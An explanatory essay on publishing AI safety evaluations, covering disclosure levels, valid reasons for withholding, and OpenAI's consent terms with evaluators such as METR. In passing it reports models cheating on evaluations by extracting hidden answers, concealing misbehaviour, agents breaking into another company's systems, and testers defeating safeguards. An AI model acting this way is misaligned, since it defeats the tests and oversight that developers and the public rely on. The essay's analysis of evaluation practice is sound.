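# How much of an AI safety evaluation should be published, and who must consent

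## What a safety evaluation produces and who has a stake in it

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a planned test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. The company that builds the model, called the developer, runs many of these tests and reports some of the results in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run others. The results can include security holes, methods of attack, company secrets and frank judgements about risk, and only part of this material reaches the public. Developers, evaluators and governments disagree about how much should be published and whether the developer must consent.

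Outside testing exists because of a conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers give a milder account. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), wrote that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outsiders can bring independent methods and more expertise. A developer can use an unpublished evaluation to correct blind spots, but nobody outside the company can rely on it as confirmation of a safety claim.

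The disagreement sharpened in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". In October Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is a third party whose staff work inside the developer with almost the same access as an employee. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's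 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI was offering far less access than an employee has.

### The layers of an evaluation

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in a month and asks an outside team to find out how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Nobody can do this pre-release testing unless the developer grants access. The team prepares 100 "capture the flag" challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses this format extensively. In each challenge, the model gets some software tools and must find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a practice computer system. A program checks whether it found the right text.

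The team will also want a version of the model with its safeguards off, which the institute considers essential for revealing a model's full capabilities. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards, and that the results therefore do not describe how the model ordinarily behaves in public use. A headline such as "model breaks into most test systems" will mislead anyone who does not know which version the team tested.

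By the end of an evaluation, the team has several kinds of material. These include the test tasks, their solutions and the raw transcripts, which record what the model read, wrote and did in each attempt. The transcripts also include the model's written reasoning if the developer grants access to it. There can be more transcript material than people are able to read. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones reported that the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

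Then come the scores. Suppose the model solves 83 of the 100 tasks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, uses this very figure to explain why a score needs a range around it: the 95% confidence interval, which estimates how the model would do on similar tasks in general, runs from 74% to 89%. A standard method for proportions, the Wilson interval, reproduces those numbers. With $\hat p$ the share of tasks solved, $n$ the number of tasks and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

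$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A second model that solved 87 tasks would have an interval of about 79% to 92%. Because the two intervals overlap, the second model may well be no better than the first. If the team had used only 20 tasks and the first model had solved 17 of them, its interval would be 64% to 95%. A published percentage therefore means little without the number of tasks.

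The choice of how to score an evaluation is often a bigger worry than statistical error. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheating attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Someone who saw only the first estimate would not know how much it depended on the decision to count cheating as failure.

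An evaluation also includes internal company information: the results of the developer's own tests, the design of its safeguards, and records of past incidents. The evaluation's conclusions can depend heavily on this information. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

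The evaluator's reasoning connects all this to a risk. In the cyber case, the team has to say whether success on practice systems would carry over to real ones, and how the model compares with human experts or earlier models. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between branches of cyber work, so weak performance in one branch does not show that a model is weak in the others. The reasoning leads to conclusions (for example, that the model would help a novice attack a poorly defended network) and recommendations (for example, that the developer strengthen a filter and repeat the test before release).

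Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes giving readers at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also ask for what was excluded and why, so that readers can tell whether a risk went unexamined because the evaluator ran out of time or because the developer refused access.

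### The degrees of disclosure

The same cyber evaluation could reach the public in any of six forms, from the most closed to the most open:

1. Nothing. Outsiders never learn that the team tested the model.
2. The bare fact of the test. The system card mentions that an outside team examined the model's cyber capabilities and gives no result.
3. An anonymised summary. The public reads that one recent model solved 83 of 100 tasks, without the name of the model or of the developer.
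4. A named summary. The developer or the evaluator attributes the result to this model, in a paragraph or a page.
5. A redacted report. The evaluator's report comes out after redaction, the removal of specific material such as the steps of a working attack.
6. A full report. The public can read everything that the evaluator wrote up.

Named summaries often appear in system cards, which the developer usually writes. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside assessors' findings there "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. METR's report on GPT-5 is an example of redaction. Lucas Sato of METR listed the removals in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

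Later forms are not always more informative than earlier ones. A pooled report, which combines findings from several developers in one public document, may not name all of them and still be more informative than a single sentence about a named model in a system card. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and let each of them anonymise non-public information, yet it discussed at length whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge. The first form was also possible in the same exercise, since any company could withdraw silently until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.

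"Full" describes only the report, and even an unredacted report will normally leave out some of the layers beneath it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, for example, advises evaluators testing dangerous subjects to explain how they built and checked their test questions instead of releasing the questions.

Different readers can receive different versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Other employees and relevant government bodies would receive a lightly redacted version, and everyone else would receive a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The company could write its own summary if the auditor confirmed it was fair.

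### The parties and their stakes

Five parties have something to lose, and each can lose it through publication or through silence.

| Party | Risk from publication | Risk from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trade secrets, reputation, share price | Trust of customers, insurers and regulators; no credit for good results |
| Third-party evaluator | Future access; secrecy of its test tasks | Credibility |
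| Government institute | National security; companies' cooperation | A public without warning; doubts about its usefulness |
| Auditor | Clients; lawsuits | An opinion that nobody outside can use |
| Public | Attack methods in the wrong hands | Ability to judge risk and compare companies |

Developers have a large commercial stake in safety evaluations. Reuters linked their caution to trade secrets, the fear that embedded staff might carry knowledge to rivals, and possible stock-market listings at valuations of a trillion dollars. One of its sources said that the material a developer guards most closely can be what an evaluator needs to judge risk. But staying silent now carries risks too. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, reported that California had sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A developer in that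 position has reason to want a favourable finding published, and the finding will persuade more people if the developer could not have suppressed an unfavourable one.

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine, and METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships shaped the design of the exercise. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. The admission is credible because it does not flatter METR, but outsiders cannot measure how far the pressure went. Such openness also does not protect an evaluator's credibility with every reader. Mother Jones argued that no investigation is truly independent if the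 company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

Government institutes that evaluate AI systems also serve their governments' interests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. A state body can use secret intelligence in a test, and may then hesitate to share some results even with the developer. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early account that it was still working out how to disclose findings relevant to national security. It also gives companies and testing exercises code names so that people outside the testing team do not learn that a test is taking place.

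Brundage and colleagues define an audit more narrowly than people do when they call anyone who tests a model an "auditor". In their terms, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or analyses a model or a company, and an assessment does either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines the evidence and assures others that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard, as in a financial audit. For the most capable AI models, they propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors". They worry that companies may shop for a lenient opinion, and that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits far larger than their fees.

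The public includes people who use the models, businesses that build on them, investors, insurers and legislators. An insurer that cannot see evidence about a risk may refuse to cover it, as some already do with harms from AI. The same paper argues that careful developers are also at a disadvantage, because a less cautious rival can make identical safety claims for less money as long as nobody outside can check them.

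### Consent, approval and review

Arguments about publication tend to mix up three questions: what reaches the public, who decides that, and whether readers learn that something is missing. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions or tone of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told its readers so. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to probe its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers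 know about this restriction, but they cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI used it.

A developer's consent can apply at more than one point. A developer consents to a test when it grants access. It may also have to consent before the evaluator reveals a particular confidential fact, as in a contract that Reuters saw, or before the evaluator publishes anything at all. "The evaluator needs consent to publish" could therefore mean that it needs consent to reveal certain facts or to release the report at all.

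A right of approval is a contractual power to stop publication of all or part of a report. A right of review only allows its holder to see a draft and comment on it. The two can look identical from outside. OpenAI and METR informally understood that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol text only for confidential material, so the process worked like a review, but the contract gave OpenAI a right of approval. METR therefore warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, each company approved which of its own non-public facts could appear, but none had a right to approve the report itself. All the companies received a draft a week before publication, after which METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

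Company review serves a legitimate purpose, because evaluators make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have scheduled opportunities to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want companies' objections recorded and any remaining disputes sent to arbitration.

Readers depend largely on the redaction statement to learn about the gaps. In it, the evaluator publicly states whether anyone removed material and how that affects the conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR decided what counted as important, and it conceded that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

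An evaluator may also hear things from a developer's staff that it cannot confirm. The developer can help by providing an attestation, a formal statement that what the evaluator was told is true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo Research under which Apollo may publish what it learned from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

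## Which reasons for withholding hold up, and how far they reach

An evaluator who leaves material out of a public report can usually give one of four reasons. The material might help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon. It might be a test that stops working once models have trained on it. It might expose a weakness in the company's security, or it might be a trade secret. A fifth reason, damage to the company's reputation, rarely appears in writing. Each reason applies to only some parts of an evaluation.

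### Openness as the default

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the most direct official guidance on this question. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), credits the Canadian AI Safety Institute with writing the guidance and calls it "a case for maximum transparency". Its starting point is that evaluators should share as much as they safely can, and this expectation grows with the system's potential impact.

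The guidance's minimum for every report, from the purpose of the test to conflicts of interest, is a short list but takes work to meet. To explain the purpose, an evaluator has to say whose behaviour the test imitates, because a model that refuses a dangerous question once may answer it after someone rephrases it hundreds of times. To explain the method, the evaluator has to give the scoring formula or code. If another AI model did the grading, the evaluator also has to give that model's version and instructions and say how far people checked its grades. The limits to report include saturation, when the leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

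The Canadian guidance lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, lessons from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that would help malicious people, and test sets that models might train on. The list does not include trade secrets or reputation, but it covers the evaluator's own material, so it does not settle what developers may keep secret.

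The same guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results, without anything that would help someone misuse a model. Governments, evaluation networks, independent oversight bodies and other trusted groups can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the detailed findings because it has to fix the vulnerabilities they describe.

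The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the Canadian institute belongs, completed its first best-practice document in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers capability tests in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps human users. These tests are the most likely to produce hazardous material, so the document gives evaluators little help in deciding what to withhold. It also does not distinguish between audiences.

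The network's guidance is much more useful on record keeping. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced and how the grader judged it, along with the model version, the provider, the test code version and all the settings. If evaluators tried to get round the safeguards, they should document the methods and the effects. The Canadian institute would keep those methods out of a public report. The two positions are compatible, because the network is concerned with what evaluators record and the institute with who may read it. An evaluator that neglected the records could publish a careful summary but have nothing to support it if a regulator later doubted it.

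### Help for attackers and weapon makers

Some biology and cyber tests contain correct answers to questions about making weapons or breaking into computers, and publishing the tests would reveal those answers. A record of how testers defeated a model's safeguards is just as useful to an attacker. This risk justifies withholding the tasks, the solutions, most transcripts, and any details of the method that would let a reader work out the attack. It rarely justifies withholding the score, the number of questions or the conclusion, since none of these reveals a technique.

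A redacted test question can still tell readers a lot about the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and one of its 28 criteria is a sample question and answer. The paper's invented example concerns a protocol for enhancing a pathogen, and it blacks out the pathogen's name, the trait to enhance, the genes and the laboratory steps. Readers still learn that a high-scoring answer contained four protocol steps of about 600 words in total and three containment procedures of about 450 words, and that the question was of middling difficulty for the test. An outside biologist could tell from this that the test demands much more than textbook recall.

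McCaslin and colleagues also guard against developers calling something dangerous as an excuse to leave it out. A developer loses no marks for an omission if its report confirms that it gave the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party supplies a statement about them. This does not require new relationships, since several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national safety institutes (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025).

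The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more cautious scheme. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among member companies, sorts information into public, trusted-network and private tiers. Besides dangerous instructions, the Forum worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report could alert malicious people to a possibility they had not considered. This is a much broader reason for withholding, because almost any alarming result attracts attention, whereas an editor can check whether a page contains dangerous instructions.

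The looseness leads to conflicting advice on whether to name the model. The Forum says evaluators should name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help. It also says they should not name a model that has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. The two recommendations conflict when a public model has such a vulnerability and it has not been fixed.

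A related rule bases disclosure on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. This is reasonable because a model that cannot help with a weapon has no instructions for one to leak. But the public then gets the least evidence about the most dangerous models, and a company that only wanted to hide bad news would publish the same way. An independent statement like the one McCaslin and colleagues propose is probably the best available check, because someone outside the company will have seen the withheld material.

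Hazards can also be temporary. The Forum would let details of a specific vulnerability circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. An evaluator who redacts for this reason could therefore state a date for reconsidering the redaction.

### Tests that models could learn

Developers train models on text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a published test, a model may have seen the answers before its next evaluation, a problem researchers call contamination. Publishers sometimes add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps people detect whether a model trained on the test, but this does not reliably keep the test out of training.

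The Canadian guidance recommends keeping part of the test secret and comparing scores on the two parts. Suppose an evaluator divides 100 questions at random, publishes 60 and keeps 40. A later model gets 51 of the published questions right (85%) and 24 of the secret ones (60%). The gap is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{60} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{40}} \approx 0.09$$

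The 95% range for the gap is therefore about 7 to 43 points, and contamination is a likely explanation. If the evaluator had withheld only 10 questions, the same percentages would give a range of about −6 to 56 points, which is consistent with no contamination. The Canadian institute has another reason to withhold a large share, because a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

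Contamination justifies withholding questions, answers and any transcript that quotes them. The evaluator can still publish the format, the number of questions, the grading method, the scores and a sample question it will not use again. Once a test is saturated and the evaluator has retired it, contamination is little reason to withhold it.

Here the evaluator may need to keep secrets from the developer too. Tests of an unreleased model often run on the developer's own computers, which could record every question. In its early account, the AI Security Institute said evaluators could protect their tests with, for example, non-logging guarantees, in which the developer promises not to keep records of the test traffic. The institute also wanted to agree with companies on how much to share so that they could trust the results and improve their safeguards, without its "revealing our full testing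 methodology". But if a company hears that its model gave dangerous answers to 40 questions and cannot see any of them, it cannot check whether the questions were sound or easily fix the fault. Sharing a few representative questions, which the evaluator then retires, would partly solve both problems.

### Company security and the evaluator's own secrecy

An evaluation may describe how a developer guards its models against theft or monitors the AI agents working on its systems. Publishing an unfixed gap in these defenses would help a thief. METR's post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for more openness about unreleased models but accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Publishing passwords, network layouts, detection rules or unfixed weaknesses creates a real conflict, but the conflict is much weaker when a report says only that weaknesses existed,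 how serious they were and whether the developer has fixed them. For example, METR's *Updates* page says that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several novel vulnerabilities.

Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can keep what they give it secure. In one of two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed, an attacker in March 2026 found a web application that a METR researcher had put on a personal cloud server. A flaw had silently disabled the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of computing credits on public models. METR did not notice sooner partly because its ordinary evaluations also use huge amounts of credits.

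In May, hackers probed METR's public systems while the online viewer it uses to publish transcripts contained a bug that could expose unpublished data. METR had accidentally included some data from sensitive models in the underlying database, which should have held nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. Its post about the incidents is an example of what an organisation can safely publish after a repair. The post describes both flaws, the attackers' likely methods and the changes METR made. METR showed it to several AI companies beforehand and made minor wording changes.

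METR sorts the company data it holds into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is what it has published. The second is unpublished results from public models, and the third is results from private models or results that include hidden reasoning. The most sensitive is information about architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR described a wider policy in February 2026. It assigns everything from model access to funding to one of six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal code name such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. Staff learn that a meeting title on a room display can reveal a client, and so can telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. The policy also warns staff against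 betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. The AI Security Institute likewise divides its staff into named groups that see only what their work requires.

These precautions protect developers' secrets and make it easier for developers to grant access, but they also limit what evaluators can tell the public. METR instructs staff not to base comments about AI companies on non-public information. Staff may report a specific published finding, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. An evaluator who knows that a public debate is based on a mistake may therefore have to keep quiet until the organisation publishes a formal report, which makes the terms of those reports more important.

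### Trade secrets

Developers have a strong case for protecting trade secrets, apart from any legal right to redact them. A company may have spent years and enormous sums learning which data and training methods produce a capable model. If a safety report reveals them, rivals gain that knowledge without the work or expense, and the disclosure cannot be undone. Developers that admit evaluators would suffer most, since companies that refuse outside testing have no report that could reveal their methods. Secrecy can also serve safety, because a method that makes a model better at biology would also help a careless competitor. The Forum keeps details of such training data in its most private tier, both to prevent misuse and to protect commercial interests. Even McCaslin and colleagues, who want fuller public reporting, do not ask developers to reveal proprietary methods.

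Apparently harmless figures can also give a lot away. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a standard model as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If a report says that training took $10^{26}$ operations and another document says that the developer used 20 trillion tokens, a rival can estimate that the model has about 830 billion parameters. The developer never published that number. Concern about this kind of leak also ran through the October 2026 negotiations over embedded evaluators.

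But facts of this kind can be central to judging risk. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used computation to decide which developers had to report. The threshold was $10^{26}$ operations for models in general, but $10^{23}$ for models trained primarily on genetic sequences. Training methods matter too, because a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the developer has not trained the model to do badly on that kind of test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. METR's note from the same summer, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, considers which information gives outsiders a view of the risk.

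Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of architecture, computation, data and training objectives. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they contributed information of their own. But Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories of information overlap substantially. For example, a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage. Independent experts would also receive test results without some of the training details they might need to interpret them.

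Describing a secret less precisely is often enough to protect it. The Forum suggests that a developer could announce that it had excluded certain material, such as virology, from the training data without describing the rest. It also says that evaluators might publish roughly how many hours they spent improving a model's performance on a test while keeping their techniques private. Similarly, an evaluator can report whether a model is above or below a compute threshold without giving the exact figure. Trade secrecy justifies withholding the fact itself, but the evaluator can still say how much its conclusion depends on that fact.

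If the main reason for concern is a new training method, the public may be unable to understand the conclusion without learning something about the method. The company has a reasonable claim to keep the technical description from rivals. It has a much weaker claim to withhold the description from a government body that can understand it and keep it secret, or to remove the finding that risk has increased.

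### Damage to reputation

A developer can lose customers, investors and political goodwill over a bad result. If this were enough to justify withholding, developers would publish mainly favourable findings and readers could learn little from them. McCaslin and colleagues point to cases in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, while patients taking it faced a substantial cardiovascular risk.

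Developers can reasonably object to unfair damage to their reputation. Readers may misunderstand a result from a model with its safeguards off, and a faulty grading program can flag a problem that does not exist. The remedy is to correct the error, add the missing context or print the company's reply, and a short delay to do so is easy to defend. Protecting a developer's reputation does not by itself justify removing an accurate result from any layer of the evaluation.

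A company worried about its reputation can cite one of the other reasons for withholding instead. One way to test its claim is to ask whether it would withhold the same kind of detail if the result were good. A developer that publishes the exact score when its model scores low on a test of weapons capability, but calls the score an attention hazard when the model scores high, needs to explain what a reader could do with the high score.

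### One biology evaluation, sorted item by item

Suppose a developer asks an outside team to test a new model before release. The team writes 120 questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments, a skill that someone trying to build a weapon might lack. With the safeguards off, the model answers 78 correctly. The testers also find a prompt that gets past the safeguards. One transcript contains a passage from a commercial collection of laboratory protocols that the developer had secretly licensed for training.

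| Item | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, question format, grading method, model version, safeguard settings | Publish | No reason for withholding applies |
| Score of 65% (interval 56% to 73%), against 52% for biology graduates | Publish | A score does not teach a technique |
| One sample question without the virus's name or the laboratory steps | Publish | Redaction removes the hazard |
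| The other 119 questions and their answers | Trusted bodies | Hazard and contamination |
| A full account of how a novice could use the model's help | Trusted bodies | Hazard |
| The fact that testers got past the safeguards | Trusted bodies; publish after repair | Hazard until the developer repairs the fault |
| The exact words that got past them | Developer only | Hazard |
| The name and contents of the protocol collection | Developer only | Trade secret |

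People could reasonably dispute several rows. The Forum would let a developer see private test data relevant to its decisions, but an evaluator worried about contamination would rather send the 119 questions to a government institute than to the developer. The Canadian institute would also let government institutes see the words that defeated the safeguards, so "developer only" is a cautious choice.

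Delaying the announcement of the weakness does the public little harm as long as the model is unreleased. If the developer releases it without fixing the weakness, people will be using a model whose safeguards the testers know how to defeat, and a 12-month delay would be hard to justify. The testers could at least say publicly that they don't consider the safeguards reliable, without explaining how to defeat them.

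The protocol collection may partly explain the high score. The team can tell readers that specialised training material probably helped the model without naming the supplier. A trusted body could check the details if the developer agreed to share them. The developer may dislike the comparison with biology graduates, but that is not a reason to remove it.

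## Who must consent when a model is tested before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, so the developer can attach conditions to every outside test. The developer and evaluator usually agree on the conditions for publication in a contract they sign before either has seen a result. If the contract lets the developer refuse publication, it can block a finding without showing that the finding is hazardous or a trade secret.

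### From the agreement to the report

The usual sequence has seven steps, and at nearly all of them somebody can say no.

1. The evaluator and the developer sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep shared information secret. Either can refuse. METR chose not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, according to OpenAI's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), because its capacity was limited and the two organisations already had a longer assessment under way.
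2. The developer grants access. It chooses which versions of the model the team may run, whether the safeguards are on, and for how long. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave was between two and three weeks. The evaluator can turn down an offer that is too limited to support a conclusion.
3. The evaluator runs its tests. It can object to the developer recording them. Google DeepMind reported that it keeps no logs of outside tests. OpenAI offers the same on request, but said that this is not always technically possible for new models.
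4. The evaluator reports its findings privately. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, as Sato mentioned in his comment, six days before the public report. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic then tried to reproduce, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither side has much reason to refuse at this point.
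5. The developer reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish. It can stop the text only if it has a right of approval.
6. The developer writes the system card. It can leave the evaluation out, and it chooses the wording if it puts the evaluation in.
7. The evaluator publishes its own report, unless the developer has stopped it. The evaluator can decline too. OpenAI said that some government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

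The evaluator cannot delay the model through any of these refusals. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely, while Meta said its testers finished before that point. An evaluator that objects to the developer's edits can withhold its report in protest, but the release goes ahead and the public knows less about the model.

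### OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators who test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they come from more than one agreement, so no single evaluator necessarily signed all of them.

Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work in noncommercial research and publications only if OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing before it appears. The evaluator also needs written permission to reveal OpenAI's confidential information, which includes anything a non-public model produces and any work the evaluator creates by using one. If the team in the earlier cyber example found that an unreleased OpenAI model solved 83 of 100 tasks, that score would be OpenAI's confidential information, even though the team wrote the tasks and ran the test.

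A model counts as "non-public" if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, regardless of its status during the test. Waiting for the launch therefore helps the evaluator somewhat. But the definition also covers individual versions of a model, and GPT-5.5's outside testers received early versions as well as launch candidates. Results from an early version that was never released would stay confidential after the launch. The evaluator would also still need OpenAI's approval for the text.

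Another excerpt is less restrictive and lets researchers publish without asking first, as long as the work is noncommercial and covers the version that OpenAI has made generally available. Their duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI similarly said in the survey that evaluators need no approval after release if they test the deployed model independently.

This freedom can produce a lopsided public record. Suppose the cyber team repeats its test on the public version, and the model solves only 40 tasks because it refuses to attempt many of the others. The team can publish this score of 40 without permission, but not its earlier score of 83. Readers learn how the safeguarded product behaves, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The two-year limit is unlikely to help much, since the developer will probably have replaced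 the model by then.

One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator who signed it could not disclose them unless OpenAI gave permission or had already made them public. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts. METR also tells its readers about the restriction. Its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

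The purpose of that approval is less clear. The informal understanding with METR covered only confidential material, but OpenAI says in its general account that it also approves publications for factual accuracy. Most factual corrections are harmless, and evaluators will usually welcome them. But the two sides can disagree about important facts, such as whether a model concealed a mistake or merely failed to mention it, and a developer with a right of approval can win that disagreement by refusing to approve the text. The communications team's presence might also make readers wonder whether OpenAI was protecting its reputation, although METR reported no changes to its conclusions or tone.

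### Conclusions that rest on the developer's information

The more an evaluator relies on what the developer tells it, the more of its report the developer can block. METR could freely publish any part of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. But its judgement of OpenAI's oversight depended partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. If the incidents had led METR to the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing it.

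The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a clearer example of what readers lose. METR listed the key assumptions behind its risk assessment in a table and summarized what OpenAI had told it about each one. Some of these assurances are quite informative, such as OpenAI's statement that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. But METR also assumed that OpenAI's models would not exceed a time horizon of 20 hours in the next six months, and for that assumption the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions.

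Readers can follow part of METR's calculation. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and extended the trend aggressively to get a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The forecast would be wrong if OpenAI had made an unusual breakthrough or was about to increase its computing power dramatically. OpenAI's confidential information may have made METR more confident that neither was the case, but outsiders can't tell why. METR said it had not verified OpenAI's assurances and had assumed they were true.

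This kind of dependence is common in METR's work. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 are labeled "Partnership", and the other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, are labeled "No company involvement". METR takes no payment for the evaluations but accepts free access and usage credits. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but the evaluator still needs consent.

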